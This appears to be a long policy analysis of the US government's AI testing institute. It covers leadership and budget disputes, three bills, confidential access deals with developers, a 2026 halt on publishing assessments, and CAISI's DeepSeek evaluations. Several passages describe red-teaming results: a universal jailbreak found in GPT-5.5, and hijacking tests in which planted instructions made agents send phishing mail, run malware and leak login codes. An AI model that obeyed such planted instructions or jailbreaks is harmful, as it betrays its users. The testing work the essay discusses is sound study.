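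Critics see the arrangement as a step towards political control of the findings. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told the Associated Press that she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in such institutions. Others think an institute closer to Trump would gain prominence and perhaps money. They have a point, because CAISI, as part of NIST, had little say over the restrictions on Anthropic's models in June.

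Both readings could be right, since an office that pays attention to the testers' work is also well placed to interfere with it. Being close to power is not necessarily a weakness. Jade Leung, UK AISI's chief technology officer, is also the British prime minister's adviser on AI, and Transformer counts this among the institute's strengths.

However, Leung's second job is public knowledge, and the British institute has its own interim director and continues to publish its work. In the American case, the public does not know which office receives the reports or whether that office can give the staff instructions. Sending a finding to the White House is harmless and probably useful. But if the same office can tell staff what to test, or ask them to soften a conclusion before Raman sees it, the critics are right. Under an informal arrangement, Congress has no document that would show whether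 the office has this power.

A permanent director, a larger budget request or a return to publishing assessments of models would support the more hopeful of the two readings. NIST's call for comments in November is only slight evidence for it, because NIST can issue guidance on methods without embarrassing anyone.

The administration is relying on others to check the companies' models. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report from December, describes a meeting between AI companies and government representatives about the voluntary accord that Trump and the companies signed in September. The companies promised to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and want an independent committee to meet by 31 January 2027 to assess compliance. They can do all of this without CAISSI, so the more hopeful reading is justified only if there is some sign that the White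 House intends to give the institute a role.

### Ten million dollars or fifteen

Published figures for the American institute's budget differ. ABC News puts it at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. Transformer puts it at about $15 million for 2026, and British funding at almost six times that.

ABC News's figure for CAISI's budget counts only the year's $10 million appropriation, while Transformer's also includes half of a $10 million loan that CAISI is spreading over two years. The loan came from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund that helps agencies improve their technology.

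The two comparisons with Britain then agree fairly well. If the American appropriation of $10 million is one-eighth of the British budget, that budget is about $80 million; if the British budget is "almost six times" $15 million, it is slightly less than $90 million. A British budget of $85 million would fit both outlets' descriptions, at 8.5 times the American appropriation and 5.7 times the total with the loan.

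The smaller American figure is the better guide to future funding, because the loan runs out. Even that figure is a maximum with no guaranteed minimum, since Congress appropriated "up to" $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

Transformer also reports that the British institute has more than three times as many staff. It has almost six times the money, so it has up to nearly twice as much per employee. That could pay for higher salaries or for more computing, since long tests of AI agents are expensive to run.

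British spending is also close to the $84 million a year that IFP thought CAISI would need for its part of the AI Action Plan.

### A laboratory run under contract

More money would not fully solve the hiring problem, because federal rules limit pay. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, new PhDs who join AI companies frequently receive twice the pay cap that applies to the great majority of government workers, and senior researchers receive five times the cap or more.

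The federation's solution is a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), a laboratory that a university or nonprofit runs under a long-term contract with a government department. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which the California Institute of Technology manages, is one example. Because its researchers are not civil servants, an FFRDC can pay them more and hire them faster. Commerce already sponsors a cybersecurity FFRDC, which MITRE operates.

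The proposal has two versions, a prototype and a full laboratory. The prototype would have dozens of researchers and support staff and might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The federation compares the full laboratory to the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million. CAISI would remain in NIST and oversee the laboratory.

Commerce could meet the legal requirements, but doing so would take time. It would have to show that no existing body meets the need and that it has enough expertise of its own to judge the laboratory's work. The second condition is a reason to keep up CAISSI's expertise in the meantime. Recent FFRDCs have taken about 18 months to set up. For example, Commerce gave first notice of its cybersecurity center in April 2013 and awarded the contract in September 2014. Several generations of AI models would come out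 during a delay of that length.

The federation cites expert advice that a sponsor should decide what research it needs and let the laboratory decide how to do it. If Commerce followed this advice, researchers could choose their methods and reach their own findings, but the department would still influence which questions they studied. The laboratory's proposed tasks include judging whether AI models or hardware warrant export controls and supporting the promotion of American exports. Having both tasks would give it the same conflict that Commerce has.

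The federation acknowledges past problems. The Energy Department tightened oversight of its laboratories after concerns about how it managed them, which led to complaints of micromanagement. Other FFRDCs have drifted beyond their original missions. The legal form does not determine who can publish or when, so the contract would need to specify both.

The federation also discusses a foundation that would raise private money to support NIST. It regards this as useful for fellowships and partnerships but too small for sustained technical work. Donations from AI companies would raise a further objection, because NIST tests those companies' models.

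### The three bills

CAISI still has no statute of its own, but members of Congress have proposed three measures that would establish it in law.

Democrats Maria Cantwell and John Hickenlooper and Republicans Todd Young and Marsha Blackburn introduced the Senate's version, the Future of AI Innovation Act, on 26 February 2026. According to MeriTalk, the bill would establish CAISI in law within NIST, widen the government's authority to hire technical AI experts, and require audits of temporary fellows, which is sensible if some of them come from the companies being tested. A version of the bill passed the Senate Commerce Committee in 2024, so the idea has had bipartisan support under two presidents.

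The House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, is better documented. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, sponsors it, and the House Science Committee approved it unanimously on 25 June. It would establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" inside NIST, which would be the institute's fourth name. The center would have no regulatory power, and developers would still take part voluntarily. Its director would gain a place in any interagency White House process on AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. This would give the institute a lawful and public line to the White House, unlike the informal one.

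The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the text prepared for the committee's vote, allows but does not require the Commerce Secretary to study moving the institute out of NIST, either to another agency in Commerce or to a new one there. This is weaker than Transformer's description of the bill as calling for a study, because a Secretary who prefers the present arrangement could choose not to commission one.

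The main difficulty was the budget. The bill authorises $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032, but an authorisation only sets a limit, and the institute receives nothing until Congress separately appropriates the money. Obernolte called the figure "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it, according to Roll Call. Transformer explains that the House Appropriations Committee had set a ceiling of $20 million, and a procedural rule stopped the committee considering the bill from exceeding it. That committee's chairman, Brian Babin, said he supported a higher figure and promised to work on it.

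The bill also lets the Secretary hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal pay rules, at salaries up to the vice president's. Obernolte offered an amendment to remove the limit of 15, then withdrew it. The exemption would help recruit recent graduates, but it would help less with senior researchers because the vice president earns far less than five times the ordinary federal cap.

The third measure, the Great American AI Act, is a discussion draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and it goes much further. It would authorise $100 million for the institute and move it out of NIST but keep it within Commerce. It would also bring the institute close to being a regulator, by having it license and oversee private organisations that audit AI models. Frontier developers would have to employ a licensed auditor, but they would not have to follow its recommendations.

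The draft also contains a provision to override state AI laws, which was too broad for most Democrats. Transformer judged in July that this left the draft almost no chance of passing in the current Congress, although its sponsors were trying to pass parts of it separately. Congress might take up one of those parts, the move out of NIST, after the midterm elections.

Those elections took place on 3 November, but the old Congress sits until 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not become law by then lapses, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it. The last known step was introduction for the Senate bill and the committee's vote for the House bill. The Great American AI Act was still a draft in July and had not been introduced. NIST was using the name CAISSI on 24 November, which suggests that the House bill had not taken effect.

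### What a statute could protect

Codification would make the institute harder to abolish, and Transformer argues that this stability might attract better staff. But in 2026 officials removed a director, stopped the publication of assessments and added an informal reporting line, all without abolishing the institute. The House bill would have prevented very little of this.

Under the proposal, the Commerce Secretary would appoint the director through the head of NIST, with no fixed term. A fixed term alone would not have saved Burns. FBI directors have ten-year terms, but Trump dismissed James Comey less than four years into his. The law would also have to limit the reasons for dismissal, and the Supreme Court has become less tolerant of such limits for senior officials. Congress could instead require the Secretary to explain a dismissal in writing beforehand. Inspectors general have a similar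 protection, but Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them in January 2025 without giving the required notice. Such a rule may not prevent a dismissal, but it makes one more embarrassing and easier to challenge in court.

Congress has firmer control over money. It could appropriate "not less than" a stated sum for the institute and keep it available for several years, so that one bad budget round would not force the institute to lay off its staff. The House bill does neither, because it only authorises spending. It would also expire five years after enactment, and the institute would then need Congress's approval again.

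A duty to publish would probably help outside readers most. Under the House bill the director "may" publish an evaluation when he or she thinks it appropriate, so a halt like the one in 2026 would remain lawful. The 16 June draft of the bill, the House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), required the director to publish the center's standards and guidelines, but the substitute text of 22 June omits that duty. It adds that publications should go through NIST's normal internal review, but only as far as the director finds this "practicable and appropriate".

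NIST's internal review could protect a finding from political editing if the reviewers are scientists and their decision is final. It cannot help with a report that officials never submit for publication.

A workable duty to publish test results would need exceptions. Some results would help an attacker, and the House bill forbids the center to publish information from a developer without the developer's consent. The center could still publish a list of the models it has tested, with the date and type of each test. Readers could then see whether officials had released one adverse result and withheld four others. The bill's annual report to Congress covers the budget, staff shortages and international competition, but does not have to list the center's tests.

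The substitute text would also affect what the center tests. The center would publish a definition of the AI systems it covers, and would have to coordinate the wording with several officials, including the president's science adviser and the director of national intelligence, now Clayton, who also leads the Super Intelligence Force. This requirement would not give the officials a veto, and the center's director could still evaluate any other system that seemed relevant. But a statute meant to insulate the center would give the White House a formal role in setting its scope.

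One clause of the bill might restrain the Commerce Department. If a developer gave the center information, no government body could use it "to regulate an activity of such covered entity related to such information". The bill does not specify whether an export control counts as regulation. If it does, Commerce could not restrict a company's model based on what the company had told the testers in confidence. Developers would then have less reason to withhold information, but export officials would need other evidence to justify a restriction.

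## Agreeing access with developers and deciding what to publish

No American law requires a developer to hand over a closed model for testing, so the institute has to negotiate for access. Developers usually want some confidentiality in return, so before any testing begins, the agreement already limits what the public can learn.

### What the agreements cover

US AISI made its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company signed a memorandum giving the institute access to its major new models before and after their public release. The institute and the companies would also research how to measure and reduce risks together, and the institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart when suggesting safety improvements. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S.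 AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the memoranda as not legally binding, so a company that stopped sharing its models might face criticism but not a lawsuit.

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind* describes tests before release, assessments afterwards and other research. CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships, presumably those with Anthropic and OpenAI, to fit Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan. One stated purpose of the agreements is to help the government understand international competition in AI, so a company that submits its model for a safety test may also be supplying material for a comparison with Chinese models.

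By then CAISI had completed more than 40 such evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Experts from other agencies could take part. The agreements also allowed testing in classified settings, which makes the results harder to publish.

The announcement was soon removed. *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (Rozen, 2026) reported on 11 May that the Commerce Department's link to it led to an error message, and later to CAISI's home page. The department gave no reason. In June, The Wall Street Journal's *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* cited unnamed people who said that White House officials had told CAISI to remove the announcement while they completed an executive order. This is plausible because the order later gave the main testing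 roles to other agencies. Removing the announcement did not by itself cancel any agreement, and the newspaper reported that CAISI was still testing models internally.

### What a developer can hold back

The two announcements summarise the agreements without giving their full terms. Neither mentions a right for the developer to review or block a report before publication, but the full terms could include either.

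The developer decides whether to submit a model, when to submit it and which version to send. If developers "frequently" reduce the safeguards, they presumably sometimes leave them in place, and testers may then underestimate what the model can do. Access to a model does not automatically include its training data, details of its design or the developer's own test results.

A British test in April 2026 shows why it matters which version of a model an institute tests. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found a universal jailbreak, a way around its safeguards, after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, and that outside testers it had engaged confirmed that the final version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. But UK AISI could not test that final version properly.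 OpenAI released the model anyway, which it was entitled to do.

The government's finding therefore concerned safeguards that OpenAI had since changed, and the public had only the company's assurances about the ones it released. The changes may well have worked. Transformer acknowledges that OpenAI could also monitor users and ban suspicious accounts. But the public learns little about a model's safeguards from being told that a government institute tested it before release, unless the testers saw the version that customers got.

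Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), called for another voluntary scheme. A developer could ask the government whether a model under development was a "covered frontier model", a category based on the model's skill at cyber-attacks. If it was, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. The access would come with conditions on confidentiality, intellectual property and nondisclosure. The order rules out using the scheme to create a compulsory licence for new models.

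According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), such a scheme could miss a dangerous model if major developers declined to take part, officials defined the covered models too narrowly, or the review was too short to find the problem. The service also notes that the 2024 agreements left out some frontier developers and did not provide for public transparency about testing.

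Officials finished the new framework by the 1 August deadline but did not publish it. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* cited an official who gave no details of its contents. tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a Croatian article relaying Axios, reported that only developers and researchers who needed the criteria and test methods would receive them. An official told Axios that the administration would not necessarily publish something just because it was unclassified.

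Even the companies may not have known all the details. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before a White House briefing, while tportal said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Both reports could be right if the final text differed from the draft. Companies not invited to the briefing might have to decide whether to join a scheme they had not read. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September, so outsiders could not check what it allowed a developer to withhold or review.

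### Why sound tests can add up to a biased record

None of these negotiations are necessary for a Chinese open-weight model. The institute downloads it and owes its developer no confidentiality.

| | Closed American model | Open-weight foreign model |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Developer must agree to early or deeper access | Anyone can download it |
| Earliest test | Before release, if the developer agrees | Usually on release |
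| Safeguards | Developer decides whether to reduce them | Tester can try to remove them |
| Repeating the test | Other testers need similar access | Anyone with enough computing power can try |
| After a tester finds a flaw | Developer can fix its service before a report appears | Copies that people have already downloaded do not change |

Suppose an institute tests 20 American models in confidence and 10 Chinese models openly. In each group, 30% of the models have a serious flaw, and the institute finds every one. It sends private notes to the developers of the six flawed American models and publishes reports on the three flawed Chinese models. Someone who reads only the public reports could conclude that Chinese models are less safe, even though every test was sound and the two groups were equally safe.

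The actual record is similar. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations under its agreements by May 2026, while the models it publicly assessed on its own were Chinese. Outsiders don't know how many of the 40 found serious problems. The AI Action Plan's request for censorship tests of Chinese models may add to the imbalance.

CAISI does publish some results for American models, because it uses them for comparison. For example, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three DeepSeek models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic. This is more useful than testing the Chinese models alone, because readers can see how both groups did on the same questions. But the comparison does not show what CAISI found in its confidential tests of American models, which may have covered different dangers.

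Some of the imbalance reflects a difference in risk. A developer can correct a closed model for all its customers at once, so a flaw it fixes before release may never harm anyone, but a flaw in an open-weight model lasts as long as people use the copies they have downloaded. The reports on Chinese models are also easier for outsiders to check. Readers can therefore be more confident in CAISI's findings on a particular Chinese model than in any conclusion drawn from its silence about American ones.

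### What the administration stopped in June 2026

The most detailed account of the halt comes from The Wall Street Journal, which relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. The newspaper reported that in early June, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while they implemented Trump's order. It names only one of these officials, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, who advises the president on cybersecurity.

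That is the only reason anyone has reported, and it did not come from an official speaking publicly. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston told the newspaper that many agencies were contributing to Trump's AI policy and praised Cairncross's work, but she did not explain the halt. Some officials saw the decision as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more control over testing. Others in the administration complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

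The order makes this complaint understandable. It puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency in charge of a classified process for measuring models' cyber skills. NIST, CAISI's parent, is only one of the bodies they must consult. The director of the NSA decides which models are covered. Assessments may go to developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not mention publishing them.

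If officials halted publication only while they set up this scheme, their reason for the halt became much weaker when they finished the framework in August. They could reply that implementing the order also includes running the scheme, but the scheme could run for years. According to ABC News, publication had still not resumed in November.

By then, two members of Congress had asked about the halt. On 26 June Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser. He accepted that the NSA's expertise was valuable but asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that public findings help other researchers and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. His office's press release, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*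 (2026), called more firmly for CAISI to resume publishing its evaluations.

In August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee concerned with the Chinese Communist Party, gave Lutnick until 1 September to provide the specific justification for blocking the assessments and removing the information about the agreements. He also asked whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda and censorship, because he had seen reports that it no longer published such results.

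Khanna sent the August questions as one member of Congress, although ABC News described them as coming from Congress, and Budd had raised the matter before him. Both men relied on press reports of the halt, so their letters do not independently confirm it. The Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* (2026) reports that five Democratic senators also wrote to the administration in August, but about its policy on limiting access to advanced models.

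The halt was not complete. In July, CAISI and UK AISI published a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyber-attacks. Officials may have exempted Chinese models, made an exception for work with an ally, or approved this report individually. Khanna's complaint that censorship results were missing is slight evidence against a general exemption for Chinese models, though a joint test of cyber skills would not have covered censorship anyway. No public document shows which explanation is correct.

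In October, FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI had developed with the institute. The questions cover knowledge that could be used for harmless or harmful purposes. Scale tested about 30 leading models, which got roughly half the questions right and usually answered even when they recognised that a question was potentially dangerous. The institute had helped to make the test, but a private company published the results.

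The available evidence suggests that officials stopped CAISI from routinely publishing its own model assessments but allowed at least one joint assessment to be published. ABC News's wording, "stopped publishing its research", is a little too broad. The public probably lost relatively little information about American models, since CAISI had published few assessments of them. It may have lost more about Chinese models, which Budd and Khanna both wanted covered.

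### British findings and developers' documents

UK AISI publishes only a selection of its findings and depends on developers' consent. Even so, in August and September 2026 it published adverse findings on models from American developers.

A British minister does not have to worry much about OpenAI's or Anthropic's export sales, whereas promoting American AI is part of Lutnick's job. But UK AISI has a reason to be tactful too, because it needs these companies to give it access to their next models.

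Other British findings appear only in developers' system cards, the technical documents that accompany a release. These documents are valuable because they come out as customers are deciding whether to use the model, and they sometimes contain results that the institute would not have published itself. But the developer selects and words the passages about the institute's tests, so readers should treat them as the company's account until the institute publishes its own.

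### Rules for publication

An institute could reduce these problems with three rules, which would work best together: a deadline for publishing, a register of tests and a duty to explain each withheld report.

A deadline might require the institute to publish within 90 days of finishing a test or on the model's release, whichever came later. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in software, normally gives companies 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. This gives the company time to act but prevents it from delaying indefinitely. A fixed deadline would also make it harder for officials to hold a report back until it was useful in a trade dispute. The main difficulty is that an institute with a small staff might miss the deadline, or publish careless work to meet it.

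A register would list each test when it began, before anyone knew the result. American law has required the sponsors of many drug trials to do something similar since 2007, because companies used to publish favourable trials and leave the others unpublished. Sponsors still sometimes report results late, but other researchers can now see that a trial took place. To protect a company's plans for an unreleased AI model, the institute could enter a code and a date, and add the name when the developer released the model.

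In the earlier example, officials release only the one adverse result from five tests that each give the right verdict nine times in ten. If the other four results were favourable, the complete record would be strong evidence that the model is safe. A safe model would produce exactly one adverse result in five about 33% of the time, and a dangerous one only about 0.05% of the time, a ratio of 729 to one. Real tests of the same model tend to share errors, so the true ratio would be much smaller, but publishing all five results could still reverse the conclusion. Readers could see from the register that four results were missing, and the institute would eventually have to publish them or explain why it had not when the deadline arrived.

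The explanation for withholding a report could be short, for example that the report would help an attacker, contains a company's confidential information, relies on classified material or describes a test that went wrong. Officials could abuse these reasons, as they sometimes abuse the exemptions in freedom-of-information law. Somebody outside the reporting line, such as the Commerce Department's inspector general, would need to read a sample of the withheld reports and check that the reasons were true.

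Of the three rules, the register should come first. It costs very little, and it can't teach anyone how to attack a computer system.

### When secrecy is justified

Some results are too dangerous to publish. Publishing a working jailbreak before the developer had fixed it would help criminals immediately, and a biological test could contain steps a novice would not know. Test questions also need protection. Scale withheld DualChem's data for much the same reason that UK AISI keeps its methods confidential.

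In most cases, however, the institute can leave out the dangerous part and publish the rest. The public learned that UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5 and roughly how long that took, but not how to carry it out. That was enough to show that the safeguards OpenAI submitted were weak.

The harder case is a model whose assessment would help attackers even if only the conclusion were published. If an institute announces that a freely available model is unusually good at cyber-attacks, it tells criminals which one to download, and nobody can withdraw the copies. This argument for secrecy is stronger for open-weight models than for closed ones, yet in July CAISI published an assessment of the cyber skills of Kimi K3, an open-weight model. The administration may reasonably have thought that defenders needed a warning. But if the warning was worth the risk for Kimi K3, fear of helping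 attackers is a poor explanation for withholding every assessment of closed American models, whose developers can still improve the safeguards.

Publication might also discourage developers from sharing their models, which is a serious objection to a strict deadline while access remains voluntary. American companies have kept giving UK AISI access although it publishes some adverse findings, which suggests that the risk is manageable. But UK AISI may be withholding the findings that would annoy them most. In June, OpenAI asked the US government to give CAISI more resources and responsibilities. It may have done so only because it preferred a civilian tester to security agencies that could delay its products, so its support for CAISI does not show that it would welcome a bad report about its own models.

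### A clearinghouse for private auditors

Another approach is to rely less on the government's own testers. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit private auditors and assign them to examine developers' models. Developers would pay fees into the system, but joining would be voluntary.

The proposal addresses a weakness in the voluntary accord of September 2026, under which companies promised to hire outside auditors. An auditor who hopes for more work from a company has a reason to be lenient. If the clearinghouse assigned the auditor, the company could not replace a strict one with a more lenient one. The fees would also support smaller auditing firms, so that a few established firms did not get all the work.

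But developers who expected a bad result could stay out. The clearinghouse would also be a federal body, and the federation itself warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of such bodies. A president might be able to pressure its leaders much as officials pressured CAISI. Private auditors would still employ their own staff and keep their own records, so an official who wanted to suppress a finding would have more people to persuade. The public would benefit only if the auditors' contracts let them publish without first asking the developer or the government.

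## Testing a foreign model: the American evaluations of DeepSeek

The American institute could test DeepSeek's open-weight models as soon as they came out. In *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an August 2026 essay in Just Security, a former State Department official recalls that the institute, then still US AISI, tested R1 within a week of its release in January 2025. The results stayed inside the government for months because the Commerce Department's leaders could not make up their minds.

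CAISI published a report on DeepSeek on 30 September 2025, after the AI Action Plan had asked for studies of Chinese models. The report included two newer models that DeepSeek had released by then. DeepSeek released another, V3.2-Exp, in the same week as the report, as Morales noted in Tom's Hardware, so some of the results may already have been out of date.

### The models and the benchmarks

CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. Of the American models, only gpt-oss is open-weight. According to NIST, CAISI used 19 benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks), 13 of which measured performance. Some benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and federal agencies.

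The main finding was that the best American model beat V3.1, the best DeepSeek model, on almost every benchmark. CAISI's later report on a different Chinese model included eight sets of scores that show how much such a result depends on which American model is used for comparison. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved.

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
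| CVE-Bench (cyber) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 |
| Cybench (cyber) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 |
| MMMLU (knowledge, many languages) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 |

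GPT-5 beats V3.1 on all eight benchmarks and Opus 4 beats it on five, but V3.1 beats gpt-oss on six. All three comparisons are legitimate because they answer different questions. An official who wants to know how far Chinese developers are behind should look at GPT-5. A company that wants to download a model and run it on its own computers can't use GPT-5, so gpt-oss is the relevant alternative. CAISI's own figures gave such a company good reason to choose DeepSeek for programming and to avoid it for cyber-defence.

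NIST also said that the best American model solved "over 20% more tasks" in software and cyber evaluations. This is a relative difference, which is easy to misread as 20 percentage points. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, Opus 4 led DeepSeek V3.1 by 12 points, or 22% more problems solved, and GPT-5 led by 8 points, or 15% more. On the cyber benchmark Cybench, GPT-5 led by 33.5 points, or 84% more. The cyber gap was therefore much larger than NIST's figure suggests, and the software gap was fairly modest.

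### Where the models ran

CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights locally rather than querying DeepSeek's own service, according to Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. Its results therefore do not reflect any filters that DeepSeek adds in its app.

CAISI could test GPT-5 and Opus 4 only as hosted services, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer them for download. A hosting company can screen requests before they reach the model and block answers before they reach the user. Such filters have little effect on a mathematics test, but they matter a lot in a test of refusals, where CAISI compared a Chinese model without them to American services that may have had them. The comparison is fair for a company choosing between running DeepSeek itself and paying OpenAI, but it is less useful for judging which developer trained its model more carefully.

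### Cost

NIST announced that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American models, despite their reputation for being cheap. The evidence is a comparison with one American model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies as GPT-5 mini. GPT-5 mini cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's V3.1 for similar results across the 13 performance benchmarks.

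CAISI matched the two models by performance rather than size, according to iHLS, an Israeli security news site. This is sensible, since customers care about getting the work done. But CAISI used the prices that developers charge for access to their hosted models, according to CryptoRank, and companies can change those prices at any time. Anyone who runs V3.1 on their own hardware pays for chips and electricity instead, so the report's figure does not apply to them. The finding is that in September 2025 customers could buy roughly V3.1's level of performance more cheaply from OpenAI.

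### Hijacking and harmful requests

In the hijacking tests, CAISI planted malicious instructions in the material that an AI agent had to read. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details. Agents based on R1-0528, the most resistant of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow the malicious instructions as the American frontier models.

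A ratio like this is sensitive to small changes in the American rate. Ticong gives the rates for one attack, which was meant to make the agent send out two-factor login codes. DeepSeek's R1 attempted to do so in 37% of tests and the American models in 4%, a ratio of about nine. If the American rate had been 3%, the ratio would have been about 12, but a company using DeepSeek would have been no worse off, so the 37% is more useful to that company than the ratio.

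Others have also repeated the ratio without its context. A June 2026 report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, applies it to "DeepSeek-based agents" in general, without naming R1-0528 in that sentence (CNAS, 2026). R1-0528 was then more than a year old, and CAISI had published nothing comparable about DeepSeek's newer models.

CAISI also used a common jailbreak to test whether the models would comply with overtly malicious requests. R1-0528 responded to 94% of the requests, and the American reference models responded to 8%. Ticong's figures differ slightly, at 95–100% for DeepSeek and 5–12% for the American models, perhaps because they cover particular kinds of request. The gap is large in both sets of figures, though filters on the American services may explain some of it.

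Jailbreaks matter less to a buyer than hijacking does, because jailbreaks mainly harm other people. Better refusals would protect those people less in an open-weight model than in a closed one, since a determined criminal can download the weights and train the model to stop refusing. The choice between R1-0528 and a somewhat stricter open-weight model therefore matters less to public safety than one might infer from the gap between 94% and 8%.

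### Political narratives

For its last test, CAISI used 190 questions on Chinese history and politics, according to iHLS, and counted how often the answers repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. NIST says the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many of these narratives as the American models did.

The figure depends on the language of the question. Ticong reports that V3.1 repeated such narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2–3% for the American models. V3.1 thus repeated them about twice as often as the American models in English and at least four times as often in Chinese.

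The people who wrote the questions had even more influence. CAISI designed the test around the party's narratives, so a model that repeated false claims by the American government could still have got a perfect score. The test can answer the Action Plan's question about Chinese propaganda, but it cannot show that American models are less biased overall. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025), an academic study, has a similar limitation. It tested R1 and an OpenAI model, in English and two forms of written Chinese, for Chinese state propaganda and anti-American framing, but not for pro-American propaganda.

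Still, the narratives are a problem for anyone who builds on these models. CAISI ran the weights locally, so a filter on DeepSeek's servers could not have caused the results. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* adds that developers who build on Chinese models struggled, in tests, to remove the official guidance embedded in them. The narratives might also affect security. Just Security cites a finding by CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, that R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when the prompt mentioned topics the party considers sensitive. CAISI's questions could not have revealed this because they were about politics and did not involve writing code.

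### What the Commerce Department claimed

Lutnick said in the press statement that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". In the report, however, CAISI did not assert that any model was superior and acknowledged limits in its methods, according to MeriTalk. The scores fit Lutnick's description on cyber tasks but not on general knowledge, where V3.1 was about one point behind the best American model on MMLU-Pro.

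Lutnick also said the report shows why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted", but CAISI tested only DeepSeek's models. Its results are not evidence about French or Canadian models, for example, which a Commerce Secretary promoting American exports might also want customers to avoid.

The statement lists adoption among the areas where DeepSeek lags, then reports that downloads of its models had risen nearly 1,000% since January. Both can be true if downloads started from a low base. But the ranking depends on how adoption is measured. According to Ticong, V3.1 received 97.5 million queries in its first four weeks on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, about 25% more than the American open-weight model in the comparison received in its first month. But figures that CAISI published in December imply that gpt-oss had more than twice as many downloads as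 R1 in the month after release.

The report itself used the administration's vocabulary. It described Chinese models as "adversary AI", according to South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025), a term that a measurement agency did not need in order to report a score on Cybench. It would therefore be too simple to treat the report as neutral science that Lutnick then distorted.

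### An open-weight developer's objections

The most forceful public criticism came from Eric Hartford, a developer of open-weight models, who called the report "a political hit piece disguised as science" in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. Hartford makes models that don't refuse requests, so he has an interest in persuading people that weak refusals are not a serious flaw, but some of his objections are good.

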